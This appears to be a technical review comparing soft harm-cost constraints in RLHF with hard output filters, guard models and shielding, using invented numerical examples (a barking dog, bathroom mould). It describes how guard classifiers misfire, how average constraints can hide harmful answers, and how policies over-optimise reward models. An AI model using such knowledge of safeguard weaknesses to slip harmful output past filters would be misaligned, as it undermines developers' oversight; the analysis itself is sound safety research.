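# Soft cost constraints and hard output filters in training language models from human feedback

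## The two methods and what is being compared

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on people's judgements of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

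Training a model only on helpfulness ratings does not keep it from giving harmful answers, because a thorough reply to a dangerous question is helpful in a narrow sense. Developers have two main ways to deal with this. The first is a soft constraint, which subtracts a learned harm score from the reward during training, with a weight that adjusts automatically. Harmful answers then earn less reward, but the model can still give them. The second is a filter after the model that blocks, replaces or rewrites harmful output, which most engineers would call a hard constraint. The important points of comparison are whether each method changes the model itself, how it fails, and how many harmful answers it lets through or harmless requests it refuses. Most experiments test only one method, so the comparison is often indirect.

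### Training from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Engineers start with a model that only continues text and train it on examples of questions and good answers until it answers questions instead of extending them. Then they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. They usually assume that the gap between two answers' scores determines the odds that a person will prefer one to the other. If the gap is 0, both answers are equally likely to be preferred, and if it is 2, about 88% of people would pick the higher-scoring answer.

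In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained, called the policy, samples several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The process repeats with a new prompt.

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for drifting away from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

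$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. In practice the penalty falls on each token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 where the reference model gave it 0.1, that token costs $\beta \ln 8$, or about $2.1\beta$. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used exactly such a per-token penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

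Training depends only on the sampled answers and their scores. Adding a harm score changes those scores, while a filter inside the training loop can change the answers, the scores, or neither.

### A second score for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. With a single reward model for both, each rater would have to decide privately how to weigh one against the other. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless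 ones below zero.

The policy then trains on the reward minus a multiplier λ times the cost. The developer sets a limit on average harm rather than choosing λ in advance. The multiplier rises while the average harm of the policy's answers exceeds the limit and falls once it meets the limit, but never below zero.

Dai and colleagues start with the goal of keeping every answer to every prompt below the harm limit (a per-answer constraint). They then replace it with a limit on the mean cost over all prompts and answers (an average constraint), because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee anything about every possible answer. With a limit of zero, one answer with a cost of +9 and nine with a cost of −1 satisfy the average constraint, even though the first exceeds the limit. This replacement is also common in robotics, where *Value constrained model-free continuous control*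 (2019) describes it as relaxing a hard constraint into a soft one, with any violation acting as a penalty.

### What an output filter can do

An output filter is separate from the policy and acts on the text the policy writes. For free text, it is nearly always another neural network, called a guard model. A recent example is HaloGuard 2.0 (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which reads the prompt and the answer as the answer is generated. After each token, it outputs a probability that the text so far is unsafe. It raises an alarm if the probability reaches 0.975 at any token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row, and the alarm then stays on.

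The guard supplies only the alarm. What happens next is the developer's choice:

- **Block and substitute.** The filter stops the answer and delivers a fallback answer. In *ConceptGuard* (2025) this is a fixed refusal, whatever the model would have gone on to write.
- **Resample.** In *CARE* (2025) a guard checks a short buffer of text. If the buffer is unsafe, the system rolls back and generates it again, until the guard passes it or the attempts run out.
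- **Rewrite.** A separate module corrects the answer. Aligner works this way, and according to *SaplingGuard* (2026) it improves both open-source models and models behind a commercial interface without changing their parameters.
- **Mask.** The filter sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the policy picks one, so the bad continuation never appears at all.

A filter can also run only during training, only at deployment, or throughout. Deployment is the most common case, and Lenin and colleagues report that most production systems now use one guard to check requests and another to check answers. But the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using one version of a guard as a feedback signal in training and another as a live filter on a finished model, without retraining that model. The same kind of classifier can thus serve either method, with its score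 used either to update the policy or to decide what the reader receives.

### One request, both ways

Suppose a user writes that the neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop for good. The policy can answer with a recipe for poisoned bait, advice on talking to the neighbour and filing a noise complaint, or a flat refusal. The scores below are invented but follow the sign convention of Dai and colleagues.

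| Answer | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned bait | 5 | +3 | **5** | 2 | −7 |
| Noise complaint | 4 | −3 | 4 | **7** | 16 |
| Refusal | 1 | −4 | 1 | 5 | **17** |

When λ, the weight on harm, is zero, training favours the bait recipe. Between λ = 1/6 and λ = 3 it favours the noise complaint, which is the desired result. Above 3 it favours the refusal, because the cost model rates that as slightly more harmless still, and the policy learns to refuse a question it could have answered safely. One λ covers all prompts, so dangerous requests elsewhere in the training data can push it above 3. Nothing checks the output at deployment, so the policy could still occasionally produce the bait recipe, though this is very improbable if training went well.

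If a blocking filter on the original policy's output replaces the harm score, the policy still favours the bait recipe. The filter blocks the recipe and returns a refusal, so the user doesn't see the noise-complaint advice either, although the policy could have written it. A resampling filter might have found that advice on the second try. If the filter runs only at deployment, it doesn't change the policy.

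If the filter runs during training, much depends on which score the learner receives for a blocked output. Suppose it receives the refusal's score of 1 for writing the recipe. The noise complaint, at 4, then scores highest, and the policy moves towards it. If the recipe keeps its own score of 5, the policy goes on producing recipes for the filter to catch. An informed filter adds an explicit penalty for each output it blocks, which pushes the policy away from the recipe whatever the refusal's score.

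### Where the ideas come from

Both methods predate chatbots. The soft constraint comes from constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent, and consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds costs with limits, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. Dai and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's book for this framework, and the book's publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

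In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) point out that agents trained with this approach either keep repeating their mistakes or face a limit so low that they avoid mistakes by earning very little reward, for instance by not moving. A chatbot that refuses every request avoids mistakes in the same way.

Filters in the training loop come from shielding, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought into reinforcement learning. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An algorithm uses these facts to work out, before learning starts, that the valve must not open when the level is above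 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing drains out. The learner can do whatever saves energy within those bounds.

Alshiekh and colleagues proposed two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and substitutes a safe action only if the choice is unsafe. Token masking is a preemptive shield applied to text. In the formula of Shperberg and colleagues, the shield removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if an unsafe token had probability 0.5 and two safe ones had 0.3 and 0.2, the safe ones end up with 0.6 and 0.4. Blocking an output and giving a fallback answer is post-posed shielding.

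When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the learner can receive either a punishment for its original choice or the reward that the replacement earned. Punishment teaches the learner that the action is bad, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. If the learner receives the replacement's reward instead, the best policy may well include unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

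The terminology has since become a little confusing. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call the two kinds pre-shields and post-shields, and let the user choose a fallback action such as braking. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) instead uses "pre-shield" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shield" for one added only afterwards. In its experiments, agents trained with the shield did better, possibly because the others had learned a strategy that the shield then kept interrupting.

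### A hard filter can be wrong

*It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) describes what a formal shield must guarantee. A shield that lists actions must offer every safe action and no unsafe ones. A shield that corrects actions must keep the system safe and intervene only when safety would otherwise be in danger. For a chatbot, this means the shield's design rules out both violations and over-refusal.

Those guarantees require an exact rule and an accurate model of the environment, and the water tank example has both. Pranger and Könighofer, who built a software library to make shields easier to use, say the remaining requirement is to specify the model of the environment. Free text lacks even the exact rule, because there is no formula for "harmful advice".

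The closest equivalent to a formal shield for language models covers their actions instead of their prose. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) translated procedural manuals, such as a company's rules for business travel, into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. For example, an agent may not book a trip before it has checked the distance, and may not book a flight for a route under 500 km. Such rules can be exact because tool calls have names and arguments. But language models did the translating, and Anand and colleagues say that their checks do not prove that the formulas capture every requirement. Another language model also has to interpret the task and some tool outputs while the agent runs.

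A guard for free text relies entirely on learned judgement. Lenin and colleagues tested theirs on matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. After ordinary training it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had learned to judge the prompt and mostly ignore the answer. Corrective training raised its average F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of harmful answers caught; 100 is perfect.) Its typical false alarms on ordinary text include "crack" in the sense of a pastry, "coke" the drink, and "kill the lights".

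Some of the error comes from disagreement over what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team gave its guard model a third label, "controversial", which a strict setting treats as unsafe and a loose setting as safe. On two benchmarks of user prompts, the largest version scored higher with the loose setting on ToxicChat (82.8, against 68.9 with strict) and higher with the strict setting on Aegis (91.4, against 76.0 with loose).

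"Hard" describes how a filter enforces its decisions, which may still be wrong. A cost model is also learned and can make the same mistakes, but its mistakes distort the score used to train the policy, while a filter's mistakes determine what a particular user gets to read.

### Three measures

The violation rate with the filter on is the share of prompts for which a harmful answer reaches the user. The violation rate with the filter off is the share for which the policy produces a harmful answer. If a policy answers 20 of 100 hostile prompts harmfully and the filter catches 18 of those answers, the rates are 2% and 20%. Users of the full system experience the 2% rate, but the 20% rate applies if someone obtains the weights and runs them without the filter. A policy trained against a harm cost and used without a filter has only a filter-off rate. Comparing that rate with another system's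 filter-on rate would compare a policy alone with a policy and filter combined.

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a harmless request, and either the policy or the filter can do it. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that cuts off an answer about preventing an overdose at the word "overdose". With a small streaming guard in front of GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 28% of responses as over-refusals across four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests. With a larger guard from the same family, the average was 11%. GPT-5 decided which responses were over-refusals and which attacks had succeeded, so the reported rates also depend on its judgement.

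## Theory: the best policy under each kind of constraint

Measured violation and over-refusal rates come from real training runs, which stop early, rely on imperfect scores and have to fit the policy into a neural network. To show what each method would produce without these limitations, this section assumes that training gives every possible answer exactly the probability that maximises the objective. The best policy under each constraint then has a simple formula, and an example with three answers is enough to compare them.

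### Reward and drift alone

Leave harm out at first. For a single prompt, the standard RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

With β = 0, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer. With β above zero, it is

$$\pi^*_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

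where Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_r)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*_r$ is the unique maximizer.

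*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. At the maximum, $r - \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must be the same for all answers. If it were higher for one answer, shifting a little probability to that answer would raise the objective.

This kind of training therefore reweights the answers that the reference model already gives. Each extra β of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e, about 2.7. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

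### Subtracting a harm cost

With a harm cost, the learner maximises r − λc in place of r. Nothing in the proof depends on where the score comes from, so the optimum for a fixed λ, which Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also use, is

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

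Call this the soft optimum. Harmful answers lose weight as λ grows, but the exponential never reaches zero.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of heavy mould in a bathroom, and the policy has three possible answers. Answer A recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas. Answer B explains how to use one cleaner safely. Answer C is a refusal. The numbers in this example are invented, and β is 1.

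| Answer | Reference probability | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B, safe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0 the weights are 0.5e² = 3.69 for A, 0.3e = 0.82 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing by their sum, 4.71, gives A a probability of 78%. Raising λ changes only A's weight, which becomes 0.5e^(2−λ).

| Policy | A, harmful | B, safe | C, refusal |
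|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| λ = 0 | 78% | 17% | 4% |
| λ = 2 | 33% | 54% | 13% |
| λ = 3.5 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| λ = 4 | 6% | 75% | 18% |
| Harmful answers forbidden | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Training on reward alone makes the model more harmful than it was at the start, because A gets the highest reward. The harm cost first has to offset this increase, and λ must be about 1.3 just to bring the probability of A back to 50%.

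When costs are 0 or 1, as here, each unit of λ/β divides the odds of a harmful answer by e. The odds of A at λ = 0 are about 3.6 to 1, and a limit of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so λ has to be ln 3.6 + ln 9, or about 3.5. Reducing the rate to 1% requires a λ of 5.9, and 0.1% requires 8.2, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

### How the multiplier finds its level

Raising λ while harm exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise only makes sense if more λ always means less harm. For the soft optimum, it does. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, put the soft optimum back into the constrained objective and get a function of λ alone:

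$$g(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda\tau$$

where τ is the limit on the mean cost. The slope of g is τ minus the mean cost of the soft optimum. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost (within each prompt, averaged over prompts) divided by β, which can't be negative. The mean cost therefore never rises as λ rises, and the right λ is where the slope is zero. If the mean cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, the multiplier stays at zero.

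The variance also gives the rate at which the share of harmful answers falls as λ rises. In the mould example, raising λ by 0.1 cuts that share by about 2.2 percentage points at λ = 2 but only about 0.6 points at λ = 4.

Since g contains only averages over the reference model's answers, a developer can estimate the right λ before training. The developer samples answers, scores them with the reward and cost models, and runs a binary search. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had already derived a function of this kind for choosing λ. Chittepu and colleagues then leave the language model frozen and use r − λc to pick the best of several sampled answers. So a soft harm penalty changes the model itself only when it is used as a training signal.

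At the limit, λ is also the rate at which the best achievable objective rises as the limit is loosened. In the example, the best value of J is 1.55 with no limit, 0.47 with a limit of 10% and 0.02 with no harmful answers allowed. Loosening the limit from 10% to 11% would add about 0.03.

All of this requires that some policy has a mean cost strictly below the limit. If costs are 0 or 1 and the limit is zero, no policy can meet this condition, and an automatic multiplier would keep rising throughout training.

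### Forbidding harmful answers outright

A per-answer constraint allows only policies that give harmful answers zero probability. By the identity for J above, the best of these is the one with the smallest KL divergence from $\pi^*_r$, the reward-only optimum. Dymetman proves that removing the forbidden answers from a distribution and rescaling the rest gives the closest distribution that contains none of them. The hard optimum is therefore

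$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{hard}}(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,/\,Z_{\mathrm{safe}} & \text{if } c(y)\le 0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Z_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the sum over permitted answers only. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, get the same formula by setting the reward of every harmful answer to minus infinity, and build a training method on it. In the mould example, B and C keep their weights of 0.82 and 0.2, which gives B 80% and C 20%.

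The table shows the soft optimum approaching this as λ grows. Kim and colleagues prove the general case, in which the objective subtracts a fixed penalty for any harmful answer and nothing for a safe one. They also bound the penalty that is needed. To push the probability of harm down to ε on every prompt, it is enough to have

$$\text{penalty} \;\ge\; (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

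where δ is the least probability that the reference model gives to safe answers on any prompt. For the mould example with ε = 10%, the bound is 4.2, compared with the 3.5 that is actually needed. The bound is higher because it uses only the extremes of the reward. If the reference model gave safe answers only 1% of the time, the bound would rise to 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that δ is above zero, since a refusal is always possible.

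The ratio of B to C is about 4 to 1 in every row of the table except the reference model's, whether λ is 0 or 4 or harmful answers are forbidden. So if the scorer is correct and gives all safe answers the same cost, neither method makes refusals more likely relative to safe, helpful answers, and over-refusal must have another cause. Refusals rise from 4% to 18% as λ increases, but only because B and C share the probability that A loses.

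One source is how a filter handles the answers it blocks. Suppose a perfect filter blocks A, which the reward-only policy produces 78% of the time. If the filter resamples until an answer passes, the user receives B 80% of the time and C 20%, which is exactly the hard optimum. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports that this approach takes about 1/G tries per answer, where G is the probability that a single try passes, so it takes about 4.6 tries here.

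If the filter instead replaces every blocked answer with a refusal, the user gets B only 17% of the time and a refusal the other 83%. Neither filter lets through any harmful answers, but the previous one delivers nearly five times as many useful answers.

The fallback filter blocks far fewer answers if the policy is first trained with a harm cost. The filter would block only 10% of answers from the policy trained at λ = 3.5, and the user would receive B 72% of the time and a refusal 28% of the time.

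### When the scorer is wrong

The other source of over-refusal is scorer error. Suppose the cost model wrongly scores B as mildly dangerous, with a cost of 0.5, perhaps because B mentions bleach. At λ = 4, the penalty cuts B's weight from 0.82 to 0.11. The policy now gives A 18% of the time, B 29% and C 53%.

Refusals have nearly tripled, as expected, but so have harmful answers, even though A's cost is still correct. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability B loses goes to A and C in proportion to their weights. Penalising a harmless answer at a fixed λ therefore makes every other answer more likely, including the harmful one.

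With a limit of 0.1 on the mean cost, an automatic multiplier would rise from 4 to about 6.3, because the policy's measured cost at 4 is 0.32. Part of that cost is real harm, and part comes from the cost model's mistake about B. At 6.3, the policy gives A a probability of 3%, B 14% and C 83%. It is then safer than the developer asked for, but it refuses a question that had a good answer.

With a hard filter, the effect of the same mistake depends on the threshold. If the filter blocks answers that cost more than 0.6, the best policy is still 80% B and 20% C. If it blocks answers that cost more than 0.4, only the refusal is left.

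Now suppose the cost model scores B correctly but gives A a cost of 0.4 instead of 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets A through every time, and the rate of harmful answers goes back to 78%. The soft method still penalizes A. Its multiplier rises to about 6, and A falls to 25% of answers, where the mean measured cost is exactly 0.1. That share is well above the intended 10% but far below 78%. If the cost model gave A a cost of zero, neither method would make A less frequent.

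An error in the scorer's output affects a filter only if it moves the score across the threshold, in which case it reverses the filter's decision. With a soft harm cost, every error has an effect, roughly in proportion to its size. Many small errors far from the threshold therefore favour a filter, while frequent errors near it favour a harm cost.

### Averages that hide harmful answers

So far, safe answers have had a cost of zero. In *Safe RLHF* their costs are negative, so they can offset harmful answers in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a policy answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at +5. The mean is below the limit of zero, although half the answers are harmful. The paper's method avoids this problem by counting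 only costs above zero.

An optimiser can arrive at such a policy by itself. If the refusal in the mould example has a cost of −1 and the limit on the mean cost is zero, the multiplier settles at about 1.5, where A has a probability of 34%, B 32% and C 34%. The costs of the harmful answers and the refusals cancel exactly, so the policy meets its limit while giving dangerous advice a third of the time and unhelpful refusals another third.

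Negative costs also stop the soft optimum from approaching the hard optimum as λ grows, because the soft optimum concentrates on the lowest-cost answers rather than on all answers below the limit. In the mould example with a refusal at −1, λ = 4 produces a refusal 93% of the time, even though the scorer correctly labels B as safe. The barking-dog example ended in refusal at high λ for the same reason. A filter that checks only whether the cost is above zero would treat B and the refusal as equally acceptable.

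An average also hides differences between prompts when every cost is 0 or 1. Dymetman calculates how much weight training must put on validity to make 90% of outputs valid. In units of 1/β, it is 4.4 if the starting model is valid 10% of the time, 2.2 if it is valid half the time, and zero if it is already valid 90% of the time. A single λ therefore leaves very different rates of harm on different prompts. With λ = 3.5 and β = 1 again, a prompt that gets a harmful answer 99% of the time at λ = 0 still gets one 75% of the time, while a prompt that starts at 5% falls to about 0.2%. If one prompt in ten is of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the overall rate is 7.6%, which is within a limit of 10%.

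For this reason, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier would need separate tuning for each prompt. If the goal is to limit average harm, one λ for all prompts is the right choice, because it penalizes harm equally on every prompt and so allows harm where it earns the most reward. The objection holds if the developer wanted a safe response to every prompt, as Dai and colleagues originally did.

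Some constraints fall in between. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model. The ideal is stochastic dominance, which means that the trained policy exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does. A developer can put more weight on the worst answers, or even count only the mean cost of, say, the worst 5%.

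Dominance would rule out the policy with costs of −10 and +5 if the reference model's worst answer cost less than 5. But dominance only limits harm relative to the reference model, which may itself be quite harmful. For training, Chittepu and colleagues replace dominance with a requirement that the improvements over the reference model, summed across the distribution, reach a set total. That sum leaves out any part of the distribution where the trained policy is worse. If the reference model's two answers cost 0 and 5 and the trained policy's cost −10 and 6, the improvement from 0 to −10 counts in full, but the deterioration from 5 to 6 doesn't count. Weighting the worst answers heavily reduces this problem.

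### Masking one token at a time

The hard optimum is a distribution over whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. One way to enforce the constraint during generation is to mask every token after which no permitted answer is possible. This guarantees a permitted answer if the model finishes, but it usually gives the permitted answers different probabilities than the hard optimum does.

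*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) shows this with a model that writes only the letters "a" and "b". The permitted strings are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40%. After an initial "a", it stops 10% of the time and otherwise adds another "a", which is forbidden. After an initial "b", it writes "a" only 1% of the time.

| Permitted string | Probability without a filter | Resampling whole strings | Masking each token |
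|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 94% | 60% |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 6% | 40% |

Both letters can still lead to a permitted string, so the mask removes neither at the first step, and "b" keeps its 40% probability. After "b", the mask forces the model to choose "a", which it would otherwise have chosen once in a hundred times. As a result, the string "ba" appears more than six times as often as it should.

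In prose, b could be an opening such as "Mix the bleach with", which this model nearly always continues with something dangerous. The mask allows the opening because a safe ending exists ("cold water, never with vinegar"). It then has to block one dangerous word after another, and the resulting text may read badly because the model would rarely have written it without the mask. A filter that resampled the whole answer would usually have returned one with a different opening.

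The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) uses a rule that permits 17 binary strings of five digits, only one of which starts with 0. A model that considers all strings equally likely should produce that one with probability 1/17. Masking raises the probability to 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the mask then forces the remaining four digits to be 0.

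To get the right distribution, the filter would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, without the filter, would go on to produce a permitted answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this chance "Expected Future Grammaticality". In the two-letter example it is 0.1 after a and 0.01 after b, which restores the 94% and 6%. For real text, calculating it would mean summing over every possible continuation. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that a common way of speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, has the same bias when it runs under a grammar mask.

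Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the missing factor with a small model, trained on 1,000 unfiltered completions per grammar, labelled by whether the finished text was valid. On average this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking did, measured by KL divergence, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. A guard model could label completions for harm in the same way, but it would often be wrong, whereas a parser always labels grammar correctly.

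A soft penalty has the same difficulty if it acts on single tokens during generation. Chittepu and colleagues find that their λ has its exact meaning only for methods that score complete answers, and is a heuristic for token-by-token methods. Training on scores for whole answers avoids the problem in principle, because the policy can learn not to use openings that tend to lead to bad answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains this way with the mask on, so the reward applies to the masked policy.

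### What a neural network can reach

The formulas for the optimum assume that the policy can be any distribution, but a real policy is limited to the distributions its parameters can produce. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that the constrained problem has a convenient mathematical structure when optimized over all distributions but loses it when optimized over a network's parameters.

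The hard optimum is especially difficult to reach because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so some chance of a harmful answer always remains. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves the broader result that fine-tuning can't in general make such a model match a distribution restricted to permitted outputs. It proposes training the model to come close to that distribution and then resampling until an output passes. The closer the model gets, the fewer tries this takes.

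Dymetman shows what can go wrong if training only pushes harder toward valid outputs. His example uses three-token sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, which are valid if the first and last tokens match. The starting model produces valid sequences about 35% of the time. The model being trained generates each token using only the previous one as input, so it has no record of the first token when it generates the last.

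The ideal result would keep all nine valid sequences in their original proportions. With the reward at five times the weight of the KL penalty, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At ten times the weight, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman measured the distance to the ideal distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When the reward was weighted heavily, the distance was about 0.67, although the same model with other parameters could have come within 0.37.

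A real language model sees all the text so far and is far more flexible, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a prediction for such models, not a theorem. But the collapse suggests how over-refusal could arise even with a perfect scorer. In the mould example, B and C keep their ratio of 4 to 1 however large λ gets. A network heavily penalized for harm may not keep that ratio, because one stock refusal is safe on almost every prompt and much easier to learn than a separate safe answer to each.

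## Theory: when a filter in the loop changes the model's weights

With a filter in the training loop, the user may receive a replacement for the policy's answer. Whether this changes the policy depends on what the training algorithm does with the blocked answer. A developer can keep the filter out of training, give the blocked answer the replacement's reward, penalise the blocked answer, drop it from the loss, or train on the replacement. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) surveyed 47 papers on robots, vehicles and other controlled systems and found most of these options in use.

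### One gradient, five treatments

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters θ along the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(s(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where s(y) is the score credited to answer y (its reward minus the drift penalty) and b is a baseline, usually the average score. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely. The average runs over answers that the policy itself wrote, so a filter can affect training only by changing their scores or by changing which answers enter the average.

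With only three possible answers, the policy can store one adjustable number for each, called a logit. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. If the baseline is the mean score, the expected push on the logit of answer k is

$$\pi(k)\,\big(s(k)-b\big)$$

In the mould example, the reference model gives the harmful answer A 50% of the time, the safe answer B 30% and the refusal C 20%. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Training starts at the reference model, where the drift penalty is zero and the mean reward is 1.3. Without a filter, the first push on A is therefore 0.5 × (2 − 1.3) = +0.35.

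The table shows the first pushes under each treatment, the mix of answers the policy proposes once training settles, and what the user receives if a perfect filter replaces every blocked answer with a refusal.

| Treatment of A in training | First push on A / B / C | Policy proposes A / B / C | User receives B / refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter until deployment | +0.35 / −0.09 / −0.26 | 78% / 17% / 4% | 17% / 83% |
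| Credited with the refusal's reward, 0 | −0.15 / +0.21 / −0.06 | 33% / 54% / 13% | 54% / 46% |
| Penalised, for a score of −2 | −0.65 / +0.51 / +0.14 | 6% / 75% / 18% | 75% / 25% |
| Dropped from the loss | 0 / +0.12 / −0.12 | 45% / 44% / 11% | 44% / 56% |
| Replaced by a refusal, logged as the policy's own | 0 / +0.21 / −0.21 | 45% / 44% / 11% | 44% / 56% |

The violation rate is zero in every row with the filter on, but with the filter off it equals the policy's share of A, which ranges from 78% to 6%.

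A filter that runs only at deployment leaves the policy's 78% share of A unchanged. If that filter resamples instead of refusing, the user gets the hard optimum (80% B and 20% C) in every row. The treatments then differ only in how many tries an answer takes, from 4.6 with no filter in training to about 1.1 with the penalty.

### Crediting the fallback's reward

Suppose the filter replaces A with a refusal and the learner records the refusal's reward as A's. The filter is then, in effect, part of the environment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes pairing the proposed action with the corrected action's reward as standard for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own output.

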